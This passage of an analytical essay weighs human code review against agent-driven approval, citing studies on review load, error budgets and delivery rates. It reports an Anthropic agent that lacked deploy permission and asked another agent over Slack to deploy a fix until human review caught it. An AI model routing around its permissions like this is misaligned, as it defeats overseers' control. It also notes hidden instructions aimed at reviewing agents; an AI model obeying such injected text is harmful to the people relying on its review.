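The average cost of a fault can depend mostly on rare, very expensive faults that a shop may not see for years. Suppose 999 of every 1,000 escaped faults cost the shop $1,000 each and the other one costs $100 million. The average is then about $101,000, so review saves money under the original assumptions. But a shop that releases 100 changes a week without review, two of them faulty, would have a $100 million fault only about once in ten years. Until then, it would see only $1,000 faults in its records, and review would seem to be a waste of money.

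Seemann separates faults that a company can correct, such as a wrong discount, from those it can't. His examples of the second kind include the faults that destroyed the Mars Climate Orbiter, a spacecraft that cost $327.6 million, and those that caused the Therac-25 machine to give patients fatal overdoses of radiation. He sees no barrier in principle to agents producing software with fewer faults than people do, but that software could still have faults like these.

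*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), a theoretical economics paper, describes how companies could end up using AI for tasks where it is likely to fail. Managers see good average results and tell everyone to use AI, and workers who want to save effort then use it even for those tasks.

Rare disasters justify human review only if reviewers can catch the faults that cause them. The Therac-25 overdoses came from a race condition, a fault that appears only when events happen in a particular order. Such faults are hard to see by reading code. For the most dangerous systems, a team would need specialised testing and physical safeguards as well as careful code review.

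Monperrus reserves high-risk changes for people to guard against rare disasters, but this works only if someone recognises the risk beforehand. The Snowflake change looked like a routine fix. Even a change to a text label can be high-risk if the label states a price or a legal right.

### Shared mistakes and missing requirements

Replacing the human reviewer with an agent also removes a reviewer who thinks differently from an agent. If two reviewers each miss 10% of faults, only 1% get past both when their misses are unrelated, but 10% do when they miss the same faults. Jain makes this objection to AI review tools, calling the second agent "just another agent with the same blind spots", but his own fifth layer depends on such an agent. Hiding the tests from the agent that writes the code makes them harder to game, but it doesn't give the agent that checks the code different blind spots.

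Monperrus accepts that models from the same family may overlook the kinds of security flaw they tend to create. He recommends several reviewers built on different models, which must all agree before a change goes through and should flag uncertainty. That should help, but how much depends on how often different models make the same mistakes, and he gives no figure for this. He also warns that an attacker can hide instructions to the reviewing agent inside the code, a problem he says nobody has fully solved.

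Incomplete requirements are a problem even for a perfect reviewer. The shop's order limit, for example, could pass every test and still turn away people in a shared office if the specification never mentioned them. Jain wants people to spend their time on specifications, but one reader commented on his essay that a full specification is harder to write than the code. In April 2026, Birgitta Böckeler wrote in *Harness engineering for coding agent users* that people who give agents a lot of freedom rely too heavily on tests the agents wrote themselves.

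Human review doesn't reliably solve this either. In the original example, a colleague read the order limit and approved it without thinking of shared offices. In *Is Code Review Dead?*, Finster concludes that a developer should express business rules as tests before an agent writes any code. He no longer reads code that passes his checks. But writing those tests makes a developer think through only the rules she realizes are needed.

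Blake Crosley, in *Agents Supersede the Reviewer, Not the Review*, uses this gap to reply to Monperrus. Crosley runs a process much like the one Monperrus proposes, with separate agents checking correctness, conventions and security, and agrees that they inspect code better than a tired person can. But an agent can only check a change against the purpose someone gave it. Monperrus reserves human judgment for unusual changes, while Crosley thinks every nontrivial change needs a person to decide what "correct" means and to answer for the result.

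Crosley's evidence comes from two blog posts, not from software. An agent found an unsupported claim in one and a misattributed statistic in the other, and Crosley had to work out what the corrected text should say. That is weak evidence for a claim about every substantial change, and a better agent might have made the corrections too. The point about purpose is stronger, because the shop has to decide whether it would rather lose some real orders or let some automated buyers through, and skill at reading code can't settle that.

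Crosley agrees with Monperrus that mandatory approval is only a signature if the person giving it can't properly examine the change. Crosley would have people define the goal beforehand and take responsibility for the outcome afterwards, which means someone must answer for code that nobody on the team has read.

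## The case for making people answer for systems instead of single changes

A third group of engineers accepts that someone will have to answer for code nobody on the team has read, and wants companies to organise around that. *The Responsibility Vacuum* (Romanchuk and Bondar, January 2026) makes their fullest argument. It describes companies that run many agents in parallel but still require a person to approve each change, and argues that past a certain volume, people keep approving changes without the understanding that once justified their approval. One way to make people answerable again is to put them in charge of something larger than a single change.

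### Authority without understanding

Romanchuk and Bondar distinguish between the authority and the capacity that a responsible person needs. Someone has authority over a decision if the organisation gives them the formal right to make it and treats them as having made it, whether or not they understood it. They have capacity if, in the time available, they can work out what the decision does, why, and how it might fail, well enough to deserve responsibility for it. Capacity takes time, attention and access to the code and its results, so even an expert doesn't have it with only two minutes available.

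A responsibility vacuum exists when a decision took effect and nobody had both. For a decision D and every possible entity E:

vacuum(D) ⇔ occurred(D) and, for every E, not (authority(E, D) and capacity(E, D))

Suppose the developer who instructed the agent fully understands the shop's new order limit but isn't allowed to merge it, and the colleague who approves it has barely looked at it. Each meets half of the definition, so this counts as a vacuum if E must be one person. If E can be a team, it may not count, since the two can talk to each other. Romanchuk and Bondar don't settle this, although their preferred examples all involve a lone reviewer.

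They describe what happens when such a change fails. The reviewer explains that the automated checks had passed. But those checks covered only what someone had thought to specify, and one of them may have just looked for the words "tests: pass" in the agent's report. The program that coordinated the agents had confirmed only that the agent reported it was finished. Every part worked as designed, yet the people investigating the incident can't find anyone who both permitted the change and understood it.

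### More changes than people can check

The model's two main quantities are G, the number of changes that need approval in a given period, and H, the number that people can meaningfully verify in that period. Just seeing that the checks passed doesn't count as verifying.

Suppose the shop has five reviewers who can each spend two hours a day on review, and each change takes 30 minutes to understand. Together they have ten hours a day, so H is 20 changes a day.

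| Changes needing approval each day (G) | G ÷ H | Time available for each |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.75 | 40 minutes |
| 120 | 6 | 5 minutes |
| 12 (the riskiest tenth of 120) | 0.6 | 50 minutes |

At 15 changes a day, the reviewers can understand everything they approve. At 120, they only have time to read the description and glance at the checks. They still approve changes, but their decision no longer depends on understanding them. Romanchuk and Bondar call this ritual review. *When Agentic Coding Breaks Code Review* uses a similar term, "code review surrender", for when reviewers can't keep up, though they may still believe that review matters. If the shop requires approval only for the riskiest tenth, reviewers have time to understand those changes, but the shop needs a way to pick out those 12 and someone to answer for the other 108.

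The third quantity, τ (tau), is the ratio of G to H above which review stops working. If the shop's reviewers could understand a change in 15 minutes when pressed, τ would be 2 and the limit would be 40 changes a day. Past that limit, Romanchuk and Bondar expect review to collapse suddenly instead of declining gradually, because reviewers would have less time for each change than anyone needs to understand it.

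The limit follows from five assumptions:

1. Agents can produce changes faster than any fixed group of people can verify them.
2. A person must formally approve each change.
3. Nobody has the job of owning a whole batch of changes.
4. The company puts speed ahead of careful checking.
5. The company assigns authority one decision at a time.

Once we grant these, the conclusion follows almost by definition, and Romanchuk and Bondar say it needs no empirical validation. They are right that some volume of changes would overwhelm any team, but the shop can't tell from this whether 60 changes a day is too many. Nobody has measured τ, and they deliberately give no test for "meaningful" verification, so if a manager and a tired reviewer disagree about whether they have passed the limit, they can't use the model to settle it.

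The sudden collapse is also doubtful, because reviewers don't have to divide their time equally. The shop's five reviewers could spend half an hour on each of 18 changes and approve the other 102 with barely a look in the remaining hour. The vacuum would then cover only those 102, but the platform would show identical approvals for all 120.

The paper has no field data, but *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) describes a company where something like this may have happened. Bashi AI, a London startup with three engineers, makes software for analysing loans. In two weeks of October 2026, the team merged 263 changes into its main version, not counting routine updates by a bot, and each had an approval from an account other than the author's. For 71 of them, an agent submitted the only approval, using the account of Manji, the technical lead. The agent looked over each change first and then usually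 ran a script that approved it if every check had passed. Manji had made some of these decisions personally and left others to the agent, but kept no record of which, so we can't say how many of the 71 were vacuums.

The other two engineers each approved far fewer than the 24 changes a day in the shop example. On days when either of them approved anything, the median was 6.5 approvals, and some of those were repeats after a routine update that took "close to zero effort". Even so, one told Manji, "I usually read a good part of the diff, but not every line." (A diff is the display of changed lines.) That engineer left the line-by-line reading to agents and concentrated on checking their findings. This might be an early stage of ritual review or a sensible division of labour, and we can't tell which from the number of approvals.

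People can also lack capacity even when they have plenty of time. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of how people oversee coding agents, quotes a participant who accepted the code and ran the tests despite having "understood the expected output but not all of the implementation". Reducing the number of changes wouldn't have helped that person much.

### Whether automated checks help

A company with overloaded reviewers will usually add automated checks. Romanchuk and Bondar think this makes the vacuum worse, though they don't claim the checks are wrong. A row of green ticks takes seconds to read and a diff takes half an hour, so a reviewer with five minutes reads the ticks. Adding checks gives the reviewer more ticks to read but no more time. Eventually reviewers get out of the habit of opening the code, which lowers H itself.

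Many engineers believe the opposite, that checks take care of routine faults and leave people free to think about design and requirements.

An experiment with 29 professional developers gives Romanchuk and Bondar some support. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), some reviewers started from a review written by a language model. They concentrated on the places the model had flagged and looked less elsewhere. They found more minor faults than people working alone, but no more serious ones, and they saved no time. The experiment shows that automated help can redirect reviewers' attention without reducing their work, although a model's comments aren't the same as a test result, and today's models would probably flag better places.

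*Impact of Continuous Integration on Code Reviews* (Rahman and Roy, 2018) reaches a more optimistic conclusion from 578,000 automated builds, in which a server assembles the program and tests it. It reports that passed builds encouraged more review than failed ones, but its own counts give little support for this, since reviewers had commented on 41% of each. A more useful result is that projects that built most often averaged 1.50 review comments per build, against 0.84 for those that built least often. This is some evidence against the theory that automated checks lead people to read less code, though active projects may simply have more of both, and the data is much older than coding agents.

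*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners, who said the effort they put into reviewing AI-written code depends on evidence beyond the automated checks. They also looked for a limited scope, a reason that fits the project, a contributor who responds to comments, and someone who will own the code after the merge. A survey can't show how the same people review code when they are tired.

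The engineers at Bashi AI said their reviews mattered when they tested a change against something outside the diff, such as real data or extreme values. One of them ran a test five times and it failed three times, though it had been "green by luck" in the automated checks. Reviews that only repeated what the checks had shown added little.

The most direct evidence against Romanchuk and Bondar comes from Vercel's *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review*, though the company was evaluating its own agent. Vercel, a web hosting company, let the agent approve low-risk changes to the code behind its website and dashboards. The average reviewer's load fell from 13 changes a week to just over 5. On high-risk changes, the share of reviews that raised a security concern rose from 6.3% to 27.2%. Reviewers seem to have shifted their attention to riskier changes, as the company wanted.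 But the share of high-risk changes that people approved with hardly a look stayed about the same, going from 12.4% to 11.9%, and a person had reviewed and approved the one change that caused an incident during the trial.

Vercel's result and the paper's claim can both be true, because Vercel reduced the number of approvals, while Romanchuk and Bondar assume that people must approve as many changes after a company adds checks as before. A passed check frees reviewers' attention if it means that nobody has to approve the change, but if a reviewer still has 120 changes to approve, it mostly gives them a reason to stop reading. No study has compared the two arrangements directly, but a company that adds checks without changing its approval rule gets the second.

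### What it means to own a system

Romanchuk and Bondar see three options for a company. It can limit its agents to what people can verify, as Ronacher and Hashimoto do with their own work, and lose much of the speed. It can let automated systems release code on their own authority and accept liability for the results, though Romanchuk and Bondar concede that this formalizes the responsibility vacuum without filling it. Or it can make a person or team answer for the results of a batch of changes or a whole system. That owner accepts that some individual changes will be bad.

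The paper gives this last option only a few lines and doesn't say what such an owner would do day to day. Site reliability engineers, who keep large online services running, use a practice called the error budget that fills in some of the detail. As Google's *Embracing Risk* explains it, a product manager sets a target for how reliable the service must be, and a monitoring system measures how reliable it is. The gap between the target and perfect reliability is the budget, and the developers may release new versions as long as some of it remains.

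According to Google's *Availability Table*, a target of 99.9% allows 43.2 minutes of outage in a 30-day month. Suppose the shop's payments team has that target. Early in the month a faulty change stops payments for 12 minutes, which leaves 31.2. A second faulty change stops them for 25 minutes, which leaves 6.2. The team can still release, but a further ten-minute outage would put a stop to releases, so the developers have their own reason to slow down and test more. Google says developers in this position become "self-policing", but that this works only if the reliability engineers have the authority to stop releases.

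*Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018), written for an online game, requires a team that has exceeded its error budget for the past four weeks to halt all changes except security fixes and the most urgent repairs until the service is back within its target. Any single incident that uses more than a fifth of the budget requires a written review with at least one top-priority repair. Both of the payments team's outages would meet that threshold. If people disagree about the numbers, the chief technology officer decides. Thurgood says the policy isn't a punishment. Changes cause roughly 70% of the outages, so pausing them is a practical way to recover.

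This meets Bovens's definition of accountability, because the payments team has to explain its outages to people who can question it and faces consequences if it does badly. The rules don't depend on who wrote the code or whether anyone read it, so a team could keep them while its agents went from 15 changes a day to 120. No change has to wait for approval while the budget lasts.

*The CASE Framework* (2026) proposes extending the budget from outages to the decisions agents make:

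budget = (1 − target) × number of decisions

If the shop wants 99% of 2,000 agent decisions to be sound, it can tolerate 20 bad ones, including overspending and actions outside the agent's authority. As the number of bad decisions approaches that limit, people go back to reviewing more of the agent's work.

Anthropic has adopted some of this way of working. In *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*, Clinton, the company's deputy security chief, explains that agents review changes and approve some of them, while people read a sample of the automated approvals, weighted towards the riskier ones. The security team now focuses more on the automated processes and a dashboard of key measures, and less on reading code and bug reports. Some codebases still require strict human approval. This is an insider's account, and it doesn't report how often the sampled approvals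 turn out to be wrong.

### Whether the owner can know enough

If the payments team hasn't read the changes, it may seem to have authority without capacity, like the ritual reviewer. *The Evolution of SRE at Google* (Falzone and Treynor Sloss, 2024) takes four conditions for controlling any process from the cyberneticist W. R. Ashby. A controller needs a goal, a way to act on the process, a model of how it works, and a way to observe its state.

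The payments team has a goal in its error budget. It can act by stopping releases or restricting its agents, and it can observe payments through monitoring. Keeping an accurate model of the system is harder, because agents may change the system 120 times a day and someone has to keep studying it.

An owner can easily miss a problem even when no coding agents are involved, as happened at Google in 2021. A program automatically reduced the computing resources reserved for services that seemed to be using less than their share. It received a wrong figure for a critical service and scheduled a cut to far below what the service needed. Google had built in a delay of several weeks so that someone could step in, but nobody had set up the program to notify anyone about pending cuts. The people with the authority to stop the cut didn't know about it, so it went ahead and caused a significant outage.

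Google now studies how the parts of its systems control one another to find dangerous combinations before they cause an outage. Falzone and Treynor Sloss report that each analysis takes weeks of an engineer's time, and that the analyses have found hundreds of ways the systems could go wrong. A company that replaces code review with system ownership should therefore expect to spend some of the hours it saves on such analyses.

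Clinton describes an agent at Anthropic that could investigate faults but had no permission to deploy fixes. After a model upgrade, it asked a second agent over Slack to deploy the fix. The security team hadn't thought of access to another agent as a kind of permission. A required human review caught the attempt, so a check on a single action made up for a gap in the owners' understanding of the system.

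Reading a sample of changes mainly helps the owner keep up with common faults. If the payments team reads a random 12 of its 120 changes each day, it will read 240 in a month of 20 working days. If 2% of changes are faulty, about five of those will have a fault, which is enough to show what the agents tend to get wrong. But a single disastrous change has only a one-in-ten chance of being in the sample, and customers may already be using it by the time someone reads it.

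So the owner of a system can't honestly answer every question that the person who wrote a change could. If the order limit turns away real customers, the payments team may have to investigate before it can explain why the code counted an office as one person. But it can explain straight away why it let agents release changes to the order page without review, and what it had done to limit the damage. That one change still leaves a vacuum by Romanchuk and Bondar's strict definition. But the team has the authority and capacity to decide whether to let such changes through, and that decision affects far more customers than any one order limit.

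### Harm that no budget covers

Error budgets work best when failures are similar and the team can repair them. Google gives the example of a program that stores people's contacts. If it sometimes fails to show a profile picture, engineers should fix it soon, but if it shows one user's private contacts to another, they should consider taking the whole service down. A budget that counted only minutes would treat these faults the same if each lasted a minute. *The CASE Framework* has a similar problem because it counts policy breaches and cost overruns against one budget, so a leak of customer data could appear as one bad decision out of an allowed 20.

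Falzone and Treynor Sloss write that privacy breaches, data loss and breaches of regulation need "error budgets of zero". A team can't use a budget of zero to decide how fast to work, because it has no allowance for errors to use up, and halting releases after the first leak won't bring the data back.

Romanchuk and Bondar limit their argument to decisions that are irreversible or very harmful if wrong. They count every merge as such a decision, but the shop can undo most merges within an hour. System ownership works well for those merges, which by the paper's own terms are not its main concern. It works least well for irreversible changes, because the owner learns of a problem too late to prevent the harm.

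When a change could charge customers wrongly, delete records or expose personal data, the payments team needs protection that works before release or limits the harm immediately afterwards. Anthropic tests rules that must never be broken, such as one that no user can read another's data. Romanchuk and Bondar recount that when automated trading became too fast for people to supervise, financial regulators responded to failures with circuit breakers, which halt trading automatically. The shop's payment system could similarly refuse to charge any customer twice for the same order, whatever an agent has changed elsewhere.

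It can also keep human approval for these changes. At 12 a day, the five reviewers have 50 minutes for each. A dangerous change may still end up among the other 108, as the Snowflake change probably would have. The payments team would then have to answer for the rule that put it there, which somebody had time to think about.

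## Does approval set the pace of delivery?

Letting most changes skip human approval speeds up the shop's delivery only if approval was delaying those changes. AI has increased the amount of code people write far more than the amount of software they deliver, and many engineers blame the wait for reviewers. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), the largest study of this gap, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. In the version dated May 27, 2026, AI tools raise commits by 180% in total but releases by only about 30%. The economists attribute the gap to work that people still do themselves, such as review. However, they didn't measure review, and much of the gap appears before a developer opens a pull request.

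### From commits to releases

Demirer and colleagues match each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who was similarly active on the same date a year earlier. Using the earlier year excludes people who were using AI without leaving a public trace from the comparison group. The published figures cover weeks 21 to 30 after adoption, when initial experimentation has subsided.

Developers may take up a tool because they are about to get busy, which would make its effect look larger than it is. To check, the economists repeated the comparison with two products that contain no AI. A paid GitHub subscription had no lasting effect on commits. Developers who took up Docker, a tool for packaging software, made about 23% more commits. Commits rose 109% after developers took up supervised coding agents, which work while the developer watches, so a busy spell probably explains only a small part of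 that rise.

| Change after adoption | Autocomplete (2022) | Supervised agents | Autonomous agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% | +658% |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +52% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% |
| Pull requests opened | +11% | +65% | +72% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | no estimate |

The headline figures are sums across the three columns. Autonomous agents take a task and return a pull request, but they can't publish a release, so the paper has no release figure for them. Only the 180% for commits therefore includes autonomous agents. Without them, the figure for commits is 145%, still far above the 30% for releases.

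With supervised agents, the gain shrinks from 741% for lines of code to 65% for pull requests opened. Some of this drop comes from wordy code. Waiting for a colleague's approval can't explain any of it, because developers normally ask for approval only after opening the pull request. Approval could help explain the remaining drop, from 65% to 20%, but so could testing, abandoned changes and release schedules. For example, a project that publishes on the first of every month will show no increase in releases even if each one contains twice as many improvements.

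The 20% is also an average of very different results. Developers who adopted Claude Code published 29% more releases, while the estimated changes for GitHub's supervised agent and OpenAI's Codex were close to zero, with wide margins of error.

### How the model treats review

To explain the shrinking gains, Demirer and colleagues model software production as six layers, one for each row of the table. Each layer combines what the layer below produced with further effort, such as checking, coordinating and making design decisions. If the output of the layer below grows by a factor G and the effort stays the same, then:

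growth at the next layer = [θ × G^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

Here θ (theta) measures how strongly a layer responds to a small increase in the layer below, and σ (sigma) measures how easily extra output from below can replace effort. In the best fit, θ is about 0.75 and σ is about 0.25, which makes ρ equal to −3. A σ that low means extra code is a poor substitute for the time spent checking it and fitting it together.

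With these values, doubling the output of one layer raises the output of the next by 43%. Multiplying it by ten raises the next by 59%, and even an unlimited amount would raise it no further. Over the five steps from lines of code to releases, unlimited code would raise releases by only about 9%. Supervised agents raised releases by more than that, which the economists take as a sign that agents also help with the later layers.

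Human review enters through a second formula:

usable AI output = the smaller of a and φ × h

Here, a is the amount of AI output, h is the hours people spend reviewing it, and φ (phi) is the amount they can review in an hour. If a team's agents produce 120 changes a day and its people can review 20, only those 20 count, and the other 100 have no value until someone reviews them.

This is an assumption, and an opponent of mandatory approval would reject it. OpenAI's team merged many changes that nobody had read, and its product worked. The model allows for this by letting φ grow without limit, so that AI output needs no review, but we can't tell from the data how close any team is to that point. The economists fitted θ and σ to autocomplete alone, because it affects only the first layer, and they describe the exercise as suggestive. We can infer from the low σ that something people do is scarce,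 but not whether it is review, testing or deciding what to build.

There is also some reason to doubt that a queue for reviewers explains much of the gap on public GitHub. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites research by Duma and colleagues in which 61.4% of agents' pull requests had no record of a human review. According to *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026), agents' pull requests are merged faster on average than people's. But project owners may read changes without leaving a formal review, and agents may get easier tasks. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) warns that studies using much the same data disagree on whether agents' changes take more effort to review, depending on which agents and projects they include.

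### A company that set out to double its output

Companies usually have stricter approval rules than public projects, so an approval bottleneck is more likely to show up there. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized customer-support software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year. The company measured productivity by merged pull requests per engineer and did not cap spending on AI tools. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The figures here are from the November revision of the study, which was first published in July 2026.

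The company reached its target in the tenth month. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. The median pull request also grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers didn't reach the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Longer hours explain at most a fifth of the gain.

To separate the effect of AI from other changes at the company, He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after starting to use AI with the change among developers whose AI use stayed the same in those months. In their preferred estimate, output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and kept rising with use, reaching a 46% gain at the level of use in April 2026. Two stricter methods put the average effect at roughly 14% and 18%, but neither result was statistically significant. AI probably raised output, but its share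 of the doubling is uncertain.

Reviewers couldn't keep up. The company had 3.1 times as many pull requests as before and only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them, so each reviewer's load doubled. Review changed a good deal as a result:

| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
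| Human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while their silent approvals roughly doubled. Romanchuk and Bondar expected overloaded reviewers to spread their time so thinly that they would understand nothing. These reviewers seem instead to have kept up a small, fixed amount of careful reading and approved more of the rest with little scrutiny. A silent approver may have read the code closely, but the figures fit this pattern much better than the one Romanchuk and Bondar expected.

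The delays are the best evidence that approval slowed this company down. At the worst point in 2025, the slowest tenth of changes took more than 66 hours from first commit to merge or closure. That figure fell in early 2026. Among changes that got a written human comment, though, it peaked at 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026, compared with about 63 before the surge. The company recovered by sending fewer changes through this more careful review, and late in the study it began approving some changes automatically.

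The company seems to have reached the limit of what its reviewers could handle and then relaxed the rule, much as Monperrus would advise. But we can't tell how much relaxing the rule helped, because developers were using AI more every month and better models were arriving at the same time. He et al. deliberately count the change in review as part of the effect of adopting AI, so their estimates don't show what would have happened if every pull request had still needed a human reviewer.

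The study also lacked release records. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, which is mildly reassuring, but the study can't show whether customers got twice as much working software.

### Microsoft's smaller gain

A second company study, *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026), found a smaller increase. It estimated that Microsoft engineers who started using Claude Code or GitHub's Copilot CLI in early January 2026 merged 24.0% more pull requests over the next 16 weeks than they would have without the tools (95% interval 14.5% to 33.7%). The estimate relies on a statistical model based on colleagues who never used either tool. Microsoft engineers already had other AI coding tools, so this gain is on top of any from those.

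The comparison holds up fairly well. When the researchers pretended that the tools had arrived in October 2025, they found no effect (−1.1%). The gain did not clearly fade over the four months. The three researchers work for Microsoft, which sells AI coding tools and owns GitHub, and they acknowledge that this may have shaped their work.

These pull requests had been merged, so they had already passed whatever approval Microsoft required. Approval therefore didn't stop AI from raising output, though it may have limited the gain. Murphy-Hill and colleagues didn't measure review or releases.

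Comparing colleagues can also overstate the gain from AI when they share reviewers. Suppose ten engineers share two reviewers, and five of them start using agents. Their extra pull requests delay reviews for the other five, who merge fewer than before. A comparison between the two groups then shows a large gain from AI, although the team as a whole may have merged hardly any more. Neither company study tests for this. It can't explain all of the gain at the customer-support company, because total volume tripled, but it could account for some of the 24% at Microsoft.

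### More work started than finished

Approval can delay each change, and it can limit how many changes reach customers in a week. People often confuse these two effects. A team whose pull requests each wait a day for a reviewer can still release as many changes as it writes, provided the reviewers keep pace. Once developers open pull requests faster than reviewers can clear them, the queue grows, so each change waits longer and approval limits how many the team can release.

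Little's law, which the operations researcher John Little published in 1961, connects the two. In a reasonably stable system:

average time to finish a change = average number in progress ÷ average number finished per day

If the shop finishes 20 changes a day and has 40 in progress, the average change takes two days. If agents let the developers keep 120 in progress but the shop still finishes 20 a day, the average rises to six days. The developers look busier, but customers wait three times as long for each improvement. The law doesn't explain why the shop finishes only 20 a day.

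CircleCI, which sells a service for running automated checks, has data suggesting that many teams are in this position. According to its report *The 2026 State of Software Delivery* (2026), the median team's activity on feature branches, where developers work on unfinished changes, rose 15% in a year, while activity on the main branch fell 7%. Only 70.8% of runs on the main branch succeeded, the lowest rate in over five years, so broken builds were an obvious possible cause of the drop.

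The success rate then improved to 76.7% in the second quarter, as CircleCI (2026) reported in July. By August, across more than 22 million runs, main branches were still healthier, checks were finishing sooner and teams were repairing failures faster. But the median stayed at about 1.7 runs a day on the main branch, according to *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem* in CircleCI's newsletter, Confident Commit (2026). The newsletter suggests that teams are using their extra capacity to start more work instead of finishing what they have.

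This weakens the case that broken builds slow delivery, since fixing many of them didn't speed up the typical team. It is much weaker evidence about reviewers. CircleCI blames review backlogs for part of the problem, but it counts automated runs, which show neither how long a pull request waited for a person nor when customers received the change. The number of runs can also stay flat while the changes get larger. DX, which sells tools for measuring engineering teams, reports in *AI-authored code has nearly doubled, but so has PR size* that the median pull request grew from 44 lines to 72 between July 2025 and June 2026.

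CircleCI also reports that the main branches of the top 5% of teams ran 10.4 times as often as the median in August, but this may not mean that well-run teams have solved the problem. *More code, less delivery* found that automated checks for the equivalent group in the February report took an average of six seconds. That is hardly enough time to build and test a serious program, so some of these "teams" may just be scripts that update a file.

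### What teams say, and what vendors count

In the LeadDev survey sponsored by CodeRabbit, which sells automated review, 45% of the 377 respondents named review capacity as their main bottleneck. Their answers were impressions, which may miss delays that happen before any code is written. A developer notices when a pull request sits unread for two days, but may never learn that the idea behind it waited two months for a decision.

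*93% of Developers Use AI Coding Tools. Productivity Hasn't Moved* relays widely repeated findings from June 2025 by Faros AI, another seller of tools for measuring engineering teams. On teams that used AI heavily, developers merged 98% more pull requests, reviews took 91% longer, pull requests were 154% larger and bugs rose by 9%.

The teams behind the 91% figure were also merging almost twice as many pull requests, so review slowed each change without stopping the total from rising. The figure therefore doesn't prove that review is the bottleneck, though people often cite it as proof. Larger pull requests also take longer to read, so the delay may have come more from their size than from a shortage of reviewers. A team in that position might gain more by asking agents for smaller changes than by dropping approval.

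The rise in bugs is also less alarming than it looks. If bugs rose 9% while pull requests rose 98%, there were fewer bugs per pull request. That doesn't necessarily mean the software was safer, because some bugs may not have been found and reported yet. Teams that use AI heavily may also differ from other teams in many ways, such as having newer code or more ambitious managers.

Surveys by DORA, Google's research programme on software delivery, had similar results. DORA's 2025 report linked AI adoption to higher throughput but also to greater instability, meaning more failed changes and unplanned repair work. This is also a correlation, and because more changes failed, it isn't clear that these teams were really faster.

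### What else could hold delivery back

Review is only one of several steps that stay slow when coding speeds up. The same article that relays Faros's figures cites an estimate by the consultancy Bain that writing and testing code takes 25% to 35% of the time from idea to launch. The rest goes on things like working out what customers want, agreeing on a design and preparing a launch. If AI cut the time for writing and testing to nothing, delivery would be about 1.3 to 1.5 times as fast, even if nobody ever waited for approval.

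Product decisions are a serious rival explanation, but none of these studies measures them. At the online shop, the developers could have ten versions of a checkout page ready by lunchtime and then wait a fortnight for the product manager to choose one. Their repository would show a lot of finished code and very few releases, which an outsider could easily mistake for a review backlog.

Slow or unreliable tests are a weaker explanation than they were at the start of 2026. CircleCI's checks became faster and passed more often during the year, and the median team's main branch was no busier. Tests could still limit a particular team, especially one whose agents generate many more test runs than its servers can handle.

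Too much unfinished work is harder to separate from approval, because much of it may be waiting for a reviewer, in which case the two are the same problem. But developers who keep six tasks going also lose time switching between them, and they may leave changes half-tested while they start new ones. A team with that problem should limit how much it starts, because removing approval would only let it release the half-tested changes sooner.

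Weak demand is a different kind of explanation because it concerns whether the extra software benefits anyone. Demirer and colleagues counted new apps in four marketplaces. On Apple's App Store, the number of new apps rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month to about 100,000 by April 2026. Yet total use of each month's new apps in their first three months didn't rise in any of the three marketplaces where they could measure it. On the App Store, the share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months grew from about 79% to 86%.

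The economists can't tell whether the extra apps are worse or people only have so much attention to give. These figures also leave out software that companies build for themselves or sell to other businesses. Still, a developer who knows that hardly anyone will use another release has little reason to publish one, however quickly her colleagues approve it.

Finally, line counts may overstate how much coding itself has sped up. In early 2025, the evaluation group METR ran a trial with 16 experienced open-source developers, who took 19% longer on their tasks when they could use AI. Agents have improved a lot since then, so the result is weak evidence about 2026. It still shows that developers can misjudge AI's effect on their speed, because those in the trial believed it had made them faster.

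### Whether anyone has tested the rule

The studies by Demirer, He and Murphy-Hill and their colleagues are reasonable evidence that adopting AI caused people to produce more. Researchers didn't assign the tools at random in any of them, but all three compare adopters with a plausible estimate of what would have happened without AI, and the trends before adoption or the placebo tests mostly support that estimate. The CircleCI, Faros and DORA figures are weaker evidence because they follow a changing mix of projects or compare teams that differ in more than their use of AI.

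Even the good causal evidence doesn't answer this question, because it shows what happens when developers get AI tools, not what happens when a company with those tools stops requiring approval. The customer-support company relaxed its approval rule, but it changed much else at the same time. Vercel's trial also changed the rule, but only for low-risk changes. None of the other studies varies the rule.

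A large company could test whether approval sets the pace of delivery by picking half of its teams at random and letting them release low-risk changes without human approval for three months, while the rest carried on as before. The two groups couldn't share reviewers, because exempting one group's changes would free reviewers to handle the other's sooner and distort the comparison. The company would then count working releases and failures, and measure how long each change took to reach customers. Counting merged pull requests wouldn't be enough, because removing an approval step is bound to make merging easier.

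Even without such a test, we can be fairly confident that human review lengthens the wait for individual changes, and that it can limit the pace of delivery when a company triples its pull requests without tripling its reviewers. We can't say that review explains most of the gap between commits and releases, and the large losses before review starts suggest that it doesn't.

The shop can learn more about its own case by recording when each change enters and leaves every stage. If pull requests sit unread for days after passing their tests, approval is probably the bottleneck. If approved changes then wait two weeks for the next scheduled release, dropping approval will only lengthen that wait.

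## Do approvals catch faults?

Waiting for an approval is worthwhile if the approver catches faults that would do more harm than the delay. The online shop's break-even formula used an illustrative figure of a quarter for the share of faults that reviewers catch. The best-known studies of code review don't provide a better figure, because researchers counted what reviewers wrote or how many faults turned up after release, and neither count shows what share of the faults reviewers caught.

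### What reviewers find in code written by people

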